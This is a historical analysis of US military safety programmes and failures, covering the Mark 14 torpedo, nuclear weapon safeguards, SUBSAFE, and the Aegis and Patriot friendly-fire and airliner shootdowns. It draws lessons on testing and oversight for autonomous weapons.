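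Captains could reduce duds by aiming for glancing hits while workshops at Pearl Harbor made lighter firing pins. The submarine *Barb* sailed with the new pins on 30 September 1943. The Bureau had meanwhile fired torpedoes at armour plates and reached the same diagnosis. It adopted the lighter pin and a stronger spring.

| Fault | First sign in combat | First effective remedy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
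| Ran too deep | *Sargo*, December 1941 | Official 10-foot correction, August 1942 | 7 months |
| Exploded early | *Sargo*'s captain turns off the magnetic part, December 1941 | Nimitz's order, June 1943 | 18 months |
| Did not explode on contact | Complaints from early in the war | New firing pins, September 1943 | About 21 months |

The delays overlap because each fault hid the next. After *Tinosa* isolated the third fault, the Navy sent out a repaired torpedo in less than ten weeks.

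### When urgency improves a weapon

Admiral William Blandy, chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, scolded the Newport torpedo station for failing to do in peacetime the work it was doing after a year and a half of war. He ordered that the Navy adopt no torpedo device until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle. The Pentagon's directive now requires much the same of autonomous weapons. In this case, the rule about realistic testing came out of the war and replaced a lax peacetime routine.

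Urgency also caused problems. A new factory rushing to build the Mark 15, the destroyers' version of the torpedo, ran short of cadmium and plated some parts with zinc instead. The zinc corroded and clogged the water strainers, which made engines fail, and the Bureau had to recall the torpedoes.

The submariners succeeded largely because they could see their failures, such as a tanker sailing on after a hit. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tunny I (SS-282)* describes a dud that the submarine could confirm because the tanker's crew ran to the spot where the torpedo had struck. Submarine crews also had a strong motive to complain, since a failed attack revealed their position to the escorts. Lockwood could also appeal to King and Nimitz, who didn't have to defend Newport's work.

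The Navy learned more slowly where failures were harder to see. The Mark 15 had the same faults as the Mark 14, but Milford found almost no complaints about it. He suggests that crews could hardly tell a dud from a miss in a fast destroyer attack. The Navy fixed the Mark 15 only after submariners had found the faults in their own torpedo.

The fault closest to a wrong-target error was the Mark 14's tendency to run in a circle, which could bring it back towards the submarine. Cox writes that the Navy never completely solved this, although no circling Mark 14 is known to have sunk an American submarine. A newer type, the Mark 18, sank *Tang*, the submarine that fired it, in October 1944. The Mark 14's circling may simply have been hard to fix, but a crew killed by it also couldn't have reported it.

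An autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong target may produce no complaints. Suppose an army fires 100 loitering munitions, and 90 of them hit vehicles, ten of which are farmers' tractors. The operators see 90 burning vehicles and report a success rate of 90 per cent. Engineers then make the software less selective, and of the next 100 munitions, 95 hit vehicles, including 20 tractors. The reported success rate rises to 95 per cent, but the number of wrong attacks doubles. An army under pressure to win would favour that update unless someone checked what the munitions had hit. Lockwood could check his captains' reports against Japanese radio messages, and he wanted to, because duds were letting Japanese ships escape. An army would have to go looking for the tractors, perhaps in territory it doesn't control, and finding them would make its weapon look worse.

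## Nuclear weapons and submarines: two American safety programmes

Fixing the Mark 14 made it a better weapon, so the Navy lost nothing by doing it. A safeguard that adds expense or reduces range or speed is a harder test of what a military will do for safety. During the Cold War, the United States had to decide whether to accept such safeguards on its nuclear weapons and submarines. In both cases, engineers asked the armed forces to give up some readiness to prevent accidents that might never happen, although neither case involved autonomy.

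### Always and never

According to Kirtland Air Force Base's *Sandia Labs documentary gives detailed history of nuclear weapons*, American policymakers decided after the Second World War to rely on nuclear weapons for deterrence. They demanded weapons that would always work when ordered and never explode through accident, breakdown, human error or malice. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which fits nuclear explosives into complete weapons, did much of the work to meet this demand.

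Safety and readiness conflict, because a device that can block an accidental explosion can also block an ordered one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could be expected to increase both. They had some evidence for this. Batteries in early coded locks ran down without warning, which left crews unable to unlock their weapons. A faulty safety device in one submarine warhead forced the Navy to replace every warhead of that type.

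### The last switch at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb's parachute opened and its trigger mechanisms engaged, as if the crew had dropped it on a target. Parker Jones of Sandia, who later analysed the crash, wrote that this type of bomb had four safety mechanisms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). One had no effect in the air and the break-up defeated two more, leaving only a low-voltage switch to prevent a nuclear explosion.

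The older design was safe only if the steps leading to an explosion happened only when a crew wanted one. But Jones pointed out that a B-52 breaking up in the air is likely to release its bombs "in a near normal fashion", so a bomb can go through much the same steps as in a deliberate drop. The last switch was not especially reliable either. Charlie Burks, another Sandia engineer, said switches of this kind had operated by accident some thirty times.

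Jones judged the bomb unsafe for airborne alert, the practice of keeping loaded bombers in the air around the clock. The Pentagon continued these flights for seven years after Goldsboro. It stopped only after B-52s carrying nuclear weapons also crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

None of these crashes caused a nuclear explosion. Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, told Congress in 1990 that the weapons' record on this point had been "perfect" for 45 years. He was right, but the record is short. The armed forces counted 32 serious nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 9 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all 32 without one would still have been about one in twenty.

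### Strong links and weak links

In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the civilian weapon makers, set limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion. In normal storage and handling, the probability that faults in a warhead would cause one was to be no more than one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime. In an accident such as a crash or fire, the limit was one in a million. By 1972 Sandia had a design to meet the second limit. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), written by a panel of three physicists under Sidney Drell, explains how the design works.

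1. Engineers enclose the parts that set off the weapon in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity.
2. Power can get through the barrier only at switches called strong links, which stay open in a crash or fire. There are two, and both have to close before the weapon can arm.
3. One strong link closes only when it receives a specific coded signal from the operator.
4. The other closes only when it senses the motion of a real attack, such as the path or spin of a falling bomb.
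5. The firing circuit also contains a weak link, for example a capacitor without which the weapon can't detonate. It breaks at a lower temperature than the strong links, so a fire disables the weapon before it can defeat the switches.

The aircraft's break-up at Goldsboro resembled a normal bomb release. It might also have triggered the motion-sensing switch in the newer design, but it could hardly have supplied the operator's code.

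Tests gave engineers confidence that each strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both would fail in fewer than one accident in a million, which meets Walske's limit. But one fire could destroy both strong links, much as one false belief defeated several checks over Iraq. The weak link is designed for such fires.

The panel called the system relatively simple and inexpensive. It entered service in 1977 on a new Air Force bomb, and by 1990 about 52 per cent of American nuclear weapons had it.

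### Sandia's warnings, 1974 to 1990

The other 48 per cent were mostly a problem of old weapons. In 1973 Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development and concluded that the older bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious risk. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls that the first opposition to a refit came from Sandia's own senior managers, who objected that it would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money was better spent on research. Stevens ran Sandia's nuclear safety department and took Peurifoy's side, so his history is partly an argument for his own position.

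Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, put the warning in writing on 15 November 1974. He asked the government to refit or retire seven types of weapon and replace four more over the next decade. Until then, he recommended keeping them on quick-reaction alert only for missions that national security absolutely required.

Stevens describes the response as "mostly delaying actions", since officials asked for detailed safety studies of each weapon. He praises the technical quality of the main study, but the studies didn't change any bombs. Sandia's engineers meanwhile burned and crushed weapon parts to see what would happen, and found, for example, that a charred circuit board could start to conduct electricity. They showed the damaged hardware to visitors, and by 1990 they had briefed some 5,000 people.

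The armed forces had arguments for delaying the refits. The Defense Nuclear Agency warned that refits would take money from future weapons. Gordon Moe, who led a safety review for the Energy Department in 1988, recalled that the Air Force's best arguments were that it had improved its fire procedures and would soon retire the few unmodified weapons left. Each argument is reasonable for a year or two, but over sixteen years the promise of a replacement became a reason to keep the old weapons. Refits began in 1984, eleven years after engineers had identified the means, a delay that a presidential task group called "distressing".

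New weapons got the devices much sooner, partly because they couldn't enter service without Peurifoy's approval, and he refused to sign the release of any that lacked the devices. He had no such power over weapons the armed forces already held.

A senior official could also get results by insisting. In the early 1970s the Army briefed Walske on Safeguard, its missile defence system, using a limit for the whole weapon that was looser than Walske's one in a million. Its officers argued that his figure applied only to the warhead. The chairman of the Army's weapon safety committee then said that his group didn't recognise any numerical limits. Walske ordered a special assessment, in which a Sandia analyst found that a single electrical fault could fire the launch circuits of one of the missiles. The Army corrected the circuits before deployment. For problems it couldn't fix in time, it accepted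 an awkward rule that crews connect the warhead only just before the missile went into its silo.

The worst delay concerned the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile carried by bombers that were kept loaded and ready to take off. Engineers feared a fire during engine-start drills, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber. In September 1980 a B-52 with nuclear missiles aboard caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles. The Air Force kept the SRAM-A on alert for almost another ten years.

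This ended only through luck and publicity. In February 1988 Peurifoy invited the council that oversees nuclear weapons to a briefing, and got no reply. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn, who was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, visited Sandia, heard Peurifoy's briefing and offered to raise it with the energy secretary. In May 1990 Energy Department officials told the Senate that all the weapons were now safe, but the directors of the three weapons laboratories gave evidence that undercut this claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). The Washington Post then reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missile on alert. Two weeks later, on 8 June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took it off alert.

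### What the Drell panel found

The House Armed Services Committee's panel reported that December. It praised the armed forces for handling nuclear weapons carefully, but found that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade. It traced part of the trouble to the review process. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the two groups that examined its safety, and most of their members usually reported to that service, so an officer who objected could damage his career.

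The Energy Department, which designed and built the weapons, shared formal responsibility for their safety, but the Pentagon could outvote it. The council had two members from Defense and one from Energy. On one of its committees, Stevens counted five potential Defense votes to one for Energy, which had no veto. The panel wanted Energy to chair the council on safety matters. It also wanted independent "red teams" to search for faults, with direct access to both secretaries if necessary, and it wanted a weapon's supporters to have to prove that it was safe rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it was unsafe.

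The Trident II, a new submarine missile, shows how much performance was at stake. The ordinary explosive in a nuclear warhead can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles per hour, and the blast could spread plutonium over roughly 100 square kilometres. A safer explosive withstands impacts of up to about 1,200 miles per hour, but it has only two-thirds of the energy per pound, so the warhead has to be heavier. According to the panel, officials could have used it in 1983 by accepting any one of three losses:

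- a modest cut in the power of each warhead;
- a cut of perhaps 10 per cent in the missile's range;
- seven warheads per missile instead of eight.

They chose full performance, judging the safety gain minor because the Navy handles its missiles in isolated places. The judgment was defensible, but the panel thought that by 1990 engineers better understood how uncertain it was. New three-dimensional simulations had shown that, for some warheads, an accidental nuclear explosion was more likely than experts had believed.

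By the mid-1990s the government had dealt with most of the panel's concerns, largely by retiring old weapons, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*. The end of the Cold War had made those weapons easier to give up, so their retirement is weak evidence that the armed forces had come to value safety more.

### Eight zeros

While strong and weak links protect against accidents, coded locks protect against people who might use a weapon without permission. Sandia Lab News reports that the Kennedy administration wanted more assurance that weapons shared with NATO allies could be used only with the president's consent, so Sandia developed locks called permissive action links. The lock prevents the crew from arming the weapon until they enter a code. Higher command sends the code with the order to attack, and the lock is useful only if the crew doesn't have the code before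 then.

Bruce Blair, a launch officer for Minuteman nuclear missiles in the early 1970s according to the National Park Service, said that the crews did have the code. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) described asking Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, what he had believed about the locks on these missiles. Blair (2015) repeated his claim that until 1977 the code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros "to enable or launch" a Minuteman.

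The documents mostly support Blair. In the 1973 manual, the code switches normally stand at 00000000. This could have been a resting position that crews changed before a launch, but Blair found no step in the launch checklist for entering a code, while the 1978 version has one. He also quotes the official 1977 history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, describing a plan to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by taking the code out of them. So until that time the crews had everything they needed to launch, whatever the digits were. The Air Force's denial about zeros doesn't address this more important point.

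The command made the change to save money. It wanted to employ fewer crew members, and to relieve the rest it planned to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. A sleeping officer can't watch his partner, so the missile needed a real lock. Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, against the rules, and that the Air Force ignored it. If so, this is the kind of hidden violation that Sagan's theory predicts. The Air Force got its first effective lock on these missiles about 15 years after the first missiles entered service, when the lock helped it cut costs.

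The Navy still had no equivalent in 1990. The order to launch came from outside the submarine, but the House Armed Services Committee's panel noted that the crew could physically launch without an outside code. The Navy was much stricter about preventing the submarine itself from sinking.

### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS *Thresher* sank, killing all 112 crew members and 17 civilians aboard. The Navy had no real guide to submarine safety at the time, according to Naval Sea Systems Command, which is responsible for the Navy's ships. The Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE, in response. *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) describes the programme's purpose as "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull keeps water out and that the crew can recover if it doesn't.

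A valve on a seawater pipe shows what this means in practice.

1. Engineers define a boundary around everything that is critical to keeping water out or recovering from a flood. The valve is inside it, and the galley oven is not.
2. The shipyard collects written evidence of the valve's material, the work done on it and its tests. The Navy reviews this evidence and keeps it for the life of the submarine. A valve without the records doesn't qualify, even if it looks perfect.
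3. The Navy certifies the whole submarine near the end of its construction, which takes about five years.
4. If a shipyard later replaces the valve, it has to control and document the work so that the certification remains valid. Since 1969 the Navy has also required regular maintenance checks for submarines in service.

In *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, Duryea describes two kinds of audit. One covers a particular submarine, which must pass it before sea trials. The other covers the policies, procedures and practices of a shipyard or other facility. A submarine audit might find a valve with missing records, and a facility audit might find out why the yard keeps losing them.

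The rules also separate the engineers from the managers who have to deliver the submarine. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, U.S. Navy*, told a congressional committee that his engineering office was the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. A programme manager who is six months late and wants to use the undocumented valve can't relax the requirement himself and has to persuade engineers who aren't responsible for his schedule. This reduces readiness, because a submarine that fails its audit has to wait while a rival's submarines are at sea.

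In the programme's first 50 years the Navy lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarines, according to J. Clarke Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired its oversight committee. The Navy did lose USS *Scorpion* in 1968, so Orzalli's statement can be true only if *Scorpion* was not certified. Five years after losing *Thresher*, the Navy was still sending out submarines that the new rules didn't fully cover, and it did not issue its manual of requirements until 1974.

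Fifty years without losing a certified submarine is impressive, but a navy that lost one every 17 years on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance of such a record. Better designs and training probably helped too. The admirals who ran SUBSAFE could hardly have hidden a lost submarine, but they are the source of most of what is known about how the programme works.

### Who could refuse, and what they could check

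In these two programmes, insiders protected safety better than outsiders. Sullivan's engineers belonged to the Navy and could refuse. Sandia and the Energy Department were outside the armed forces, but they could only warn about weapons already in service. Peurifoy got his safety devices into new weapons, which needed his signature, but spent sixteen years arguing about the old ones. The power to refuse seems to have mattered more than being outside the military, as long as the person who held it wasn't responsible for the delivery date.

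When *Thresher* sank, nobody could claim that her safety systems had worked. After Goldsboro, people could correctly say either that the last switch had worked, as an official might, or that three of the four safeguards had been useless, as an engineer might. Acting on the official's view took less effort. The dead aboard *Thresher* were also the Navy's own people and the civilians who worked with them.

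SUBSAFE's "maximum reasonable assurance" is about as vague as the Pentagon's 1984 directive on nuclear weapons, which asked for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements". But SUBSAFE turned its phrase into thousands of yes-or-no questions that an auditor can answer, such as whether a particular weld has its test record. Walske's figure of one in a million sounded more exact, but the House Armed Services Committee's panel said that nobody could physically confirm such a figure for every contingency. People could check whether a weapon had strong and weak links, so everyone knew that nearly half the weapons lacked them, but without a veto this knowledge wasn't enough to get them fixed.

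An army could write some rules for autonomous weapons in the same form. An auditor could check whether every munition in a unit carries the software version that passed its tests, and could ground those that don't. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is much harder to break down into such questions. SUBSAFE also addresses an easier problem, because it protects submarines from seawater, while autonomous weapons face enemies who look for weaknesses that the engineers forgot to test.

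## The Aegis air defence system at sea

Aegis defends American cruisers and destroyers against aircraft and missiles. It can choose its own targets, because a crew facing several missiles at once may not have time to approve each shot. In its most automatic mode, it fits the American directive's definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Aegis cruisers shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and an American fighter in 2024, and in both cases the captain decided to fire.

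### From radar track to missile

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry into the first case. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) draws on the ship's computer tapes, which recorded each step of the engagement.

1. The ship's radar detects an aircraft. The computers give it a track number and keep updating its position, course, speed and altitude.
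2. The ship sends a radio query, and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code. The Navy calls this identification, friend or foe (IFF).
3. An operator labels the track, for example as a friend, an unknown or an assumed enemy.
4. The crew warns the aircraft by radio.
5. If it keeps coming, an operator asks to point a guidance radar at it. The air-defence coordinator approves this and selects a weapon, and the captain turns a key to allow the launch.
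6. The missile flies out and, in the last seconds, homes in on the guidance radar's reflection from the target.

The crew can choose how many of these steps to leave to the computers. In the most manual setting, operators pick the target and order each launch. In intermediate settings, the computers rank the threats and prepare the shot, but a person still orders it. In the most automatic setting, the ship fires at any track that meets conditions the captain has set, unless someone stops it.

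The captain sets such conditions through doctrine statements, which are if-then rules loaded into the computers. They can also govern identification and alerts. On the day of the 1988 shootdown, one statement made the ship query tracks once a minute if they were more than five nautical miles away. Another relabelled unidentified aircraft as assumed enemies if they were at least 30 miles away, at 55,000 feet or higher, and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. A third was meant to alert the crew to inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 miles away. The airliner seems to fit that description, but Fogarty found that no target set off an alert, and he gave no reason in that finding.

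With a doctrine statement, the captain decides how to treat a target before he has seen it. A rule to fire only at objects faster than 1,150 knots would spare every airliner, since an Airbus cruises at about 450, but it would also let slower missiles through. If the captain lowers the limit to stop them, he has to rely on altitude or transponder replies to tell missiles from aircraft.

### USS *Vincennes*, 3 July 1988

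In the summer of 1988 the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake the year before, and commanders had since told captains that they didn't have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. On the morning of 3 July the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, under Captain Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats that had fired at its helicopter.

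Iran Air Flight 655 then took off for Dubai with 290 people aboard. It left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used.

| Time (GMT) | Flight 655 in the Aegis data | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | Opened a track and checked the airline timetable |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, about 6,200 feet, climbing | Reported an F-14 fighter |
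| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, climbing | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | Rogers held fire |
| 06:53 | 15 miles, over 11,000 feet, climbing | Began to report that it was descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, over 12,000 feet, climbing | Rogers turned the key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, climbing | Fired the first of two missiles |
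| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

Everyone aboard the airliner died. Rogers had known of a possible air threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and had spent much of that time on the gunboats. One of his two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks. He also could not wait long. Iran's air-launched missiles could reach up to 13 miles, and his own missiles became less effective inside 10. At 380 knots an aircraft covers a mile in about nine and a half seconds, so holding fire at 20 miles gained him little more than a minute.

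### How the crew came to see a fighter

The misidentification began with a transponder code. Any aircraft can reply in Mode III, but airliners don't use Mode II, and American intelligence linked one Mode II code to Iranian F-14s. An operator checking Flight 655 saw that code on a separate device at his console. The device picked up replies only from an area he had to move by hand, and he left that area over the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The Aegis computers held only the airliner's correct civilian code.

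He announced a possible F-14 to the whole team, and another operator attached that label to the track on the large screens in front of the captain. One officer did say "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but nobody followed up.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. From about 15 miles out, a petty officer coordinating tactical information kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, though his own console would have shown it climbing. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have called out ranges that others mistook for altitudes, or confused the two numbers himself. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously distort the evidence to fit.

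Three other people backed up the report of a descent, but they may not have reached that conclusion independently. If they did not, one shared mistake could have caused several checks to fail at once, as over Iraq. Witnesses also misremembered what happened. One supervisor recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away, but Fogarty found that this was its height as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

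A reused track number may have added to the confusion. *Vincennes* first labelled the airliner 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from the American frigate USS *Sides*. A British warship then used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Someone on *Vincennes* called up that aircraft's data for five seconds, including its speed of 448 knots. After the shootdown, the ship reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, about 60 knots faster than its actual speed. The similarity between the two speeds could be a coincidence, and Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link.

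The large screens could not display altitude. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to select it, read its altitude off a small display and compare that with the next reading. Rogers's air-defence adviser had such a display directly in front of him but didn't check it. He said he had "no reason to doubt" the people making the reports.

Rogers had given this adviser much of the air-defence coordinator's job, and the adviser also had to talk to headquarters by radio. The officer in the coordinator's seat had not finished qualifying for it. In the last minute, when his console prompted him to select a weapon, he repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons.

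Headquarters approved the engagement on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. But the commander there had no usable data link and relied on reports from *Vincennes*, so his approval added no independent check. People aboard *Sides*, about 18 miles away, had information that could have corrected the *Vincennes* crew, but it never reached Rogers. One sailor on *Sides* identified a flight carrying pilgrims, and another witness remembered people yelling about an airliner.

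### Control without a check

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, that nobody was culpable and that Aegis had worked as designed. He also wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had used only the computers' data. The crew's mistake was the opposite of automation bias, because they trusted one another's reports over correct data from the machine.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, and he censured an officer. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The defense secretary ordered the censure withdrawn, according to the U.S. Department of Defense file.

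If Crowe was right, a better display might not have saved the airliner, because the captain was looking for proof that the aircraft was harmless. Crowe told reporters that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). It's hard to see how a climbing airliner could have provided it. Local guidance required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy. It also warned that a suicide attacker would probably behave normally until the last moment, so normal behaviour couldn't show that an aircraft was harmless.

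The crew treated the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility, but it was weak evidence. They sent five warnings on a military frequency that airliners weren't expected to answer. They sent four more on the civilian emergency frequency, but these didn't make clear which aircraft they were for. Fogarty also thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to be listening to that frequency.

Judging by the traffic from Bandar Abbas, the aircraft was more likely to be an airliner than an F-14, since at least six airliners were due to leave that day and F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day from there. But the Navy's recent experience made an airliner seem less likely, because only two of the 150 aircraft its ships had challenged in the Gulf in the previous month were airliners.

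Leaving the decision to the computers might not have prevented the shootdown. If Rogers had set Aegis to fire only at the kind of high, fast aircraft described in his doctrine statement, it would not have fired at Flight 655. But his crew had told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. If Aegis had applied that rule automatically, it would have launched the missiles more than a minute earlier than Rogers did.

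### What the investigation asked the Navy to change

Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the IFF box follow the selected aircraft. Crowe also wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and to separate crucial information from the rest.

Fogarty proposed improving training with a fleet-wide guide to identifying aircraft in crowded skies and with missile exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners. *Vincennes* had gone to the Gulf with the Navy's highest readiness rating, but it left early and so missed two exercises designed for the region. In May it had practised against 17 attacking aircraft amid normal air traffic near the Philippines. But the crew had told friend from enemy mainly by an encrypted transponder reply that only friendly forces send. Neither airliners nor enemy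 aircraft send it, so the exercise gave the crew little practice at telling them apart.

He wanted the captain to strengthen the coordinator's role and free the air-defence adviser from radio duty. Crowe wanted one of the two to confirm any important report that changed the understanding of the situation just before firing. Fogarty saw no need to change the rules of engagement, but Crist said he would have the guidance on aircraft from Iran corrected.

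These papers date from July and August 1988, so they record what senior officers wanted fixed but cannot show which changes reached the ships. The next case is only a rough test of whether any did, because it happened 36 years later under different conditions.

### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* reached the Red Sea on 18 December 2024 to help protect the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. Early on 22 December, local time, the cruiser fired at two F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier and targeted a third. The two crew members of the first jet ejected just before the missile reached them, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

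The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which covers the investigation in detail, reports that the IFF equipment had kept failing for weeks before the shootdown and that Link 16, the network that shares tracks between ships and aircraft, had suffered regular outages. The strike group left the IFF faults largely unaddressed.

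The ships also had little practice together. *Gettysburg* and the carrier spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart. One official wished a joint exercise had lasted longer than two days, because the crews found out what didn't work and then had to move on to the next item.

On the night itself, the errors built up over several hours.

- The carrier's air wing used an air-defence plan that the responsible commander had not fully approved and that not every unit had received.
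- Link 16 was down for about three hours and came back more than two hours before the shootdown.
- The Houthis responded sooner than expected, so commanders switched some strike aircraft to defending the ships. *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and called his superiors to object.
- A new watch took over in the ship's combat information centre without knowing about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025).
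- The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and someone labelled the two jets "unknown".

The crew then mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* notes that the first jet was a tanker on its approach to the carrier. The strike group's lawyer noticed that the supposed missile carried friendly tracks, and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer running the group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. *Gettysburg* fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the first jet.

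The investigators were much harsher than Fogarty. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that they found Hodges's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". He had lost track of what was happening, and his team couldn't help him catch up. According to Business Insider, enough information was available to show that the decisions to fire were wrong, so the faulty equipment doesn't fully explain them.

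Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation and commanded a different carrier strike group, advised the Navy to send the report to dozens of units so they could change their practices. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in the public version, so outsiders can't tell exactly which changes it ordered.

### The same weaknesses, 36 years later

The altitude problem seems not to have recurred. Air Force Times doesn't mention anyone on *Gettysburg* misreading a climb or descent. That could be because a change to the displays worked, or because this crew made a different kind of mistake, since it had trouble telling its own jets from missiles.

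The failures of teamwork on the two ships look more alike. On both, a wrong label helped lead to a launch, and nobody checked it against the other evidence in time. The Navy's summary of the *Gettysburg* case lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes. Crowe had asked for something similar in 1988, with an officer confirming crucial reports before the captain fired. Such failures are harder to fix than a missing number on a screen, because a junior officer may have to contradict a captain who expects an attack.

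*Gettysburg*'s equipment in 2024 was worse than that of *Vincennes*, whose crew had misreported good data. *Gettysburg* went into action with an identification system that had been failing for weeks. A submarine that failed its SUBSAFE audit would have had to stay in port. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the strike group's equipment and training. Each fault may have seemed tolerable on its own, and nobody with the power to hold the ship back assessed their combined risk.

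The Navy removed Hodges from command within weeks although *Gettysburg* killed nobody, whereas Rogers's superiors cleared him after *Vincennes* killed 290 foreign civilians. This fits the argument that armed forces take errors more seriously when their own people are in danger. But Rogers was in a gunfight and had false reports of a diving fighter, while Hodges was shooting at aircraft from his own strike group. Those circumstances could also explain the difference, and two cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Even in 2024, some of the aircrew thought the Navy was doing too little. Accounts of the shootdown appeared on social media before the investigation was public, and the investigators found that the crews were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat.

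## The Patriot air defence system on land

The US Army's Patriot system defends troops and bases on land against aircraft and missiles. In its automatic mode, it fires unless its crew intervenes, whereas on *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* the captain decided to fire. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The crews had mostly done what the Army taught them, so the case shows that soldiers who follow doctrine can still shoot down friendly aircraft when the doctrine doesn't fit the war they are in.

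### How Patriot classifies a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station for the crew. When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it by comparing its speed, altitude, angle of descent and other features with preset criteria. The categories include aircraft, tactical ballistic missiles (short-range rockets that fall steeply on their targets) and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on a radar's signal). The battery also sends the same kind of friend-or-foe query as Aegis ships.

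In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats but can't fire until an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires at any target that meets the criteria unless an operator stops it. The crew can still abort the missile in flight.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, the Army's earlier defence against nuclear missiles. Hawley is an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. Safeguard was designed for use at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would have accepted almost any risk of error. Patriot operates in the lower sky, where friendly jets fly and objects are much easier to misidentify. Hawley calls its software "brittle" because it handles ambiguous cases poorly. The automatic mode also has few points at which an operator can influence an engagement without stopping it.

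### From forbidden mode to default

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. It then upgraded the system to shoot at ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic and fired at Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but no battery shot one down.

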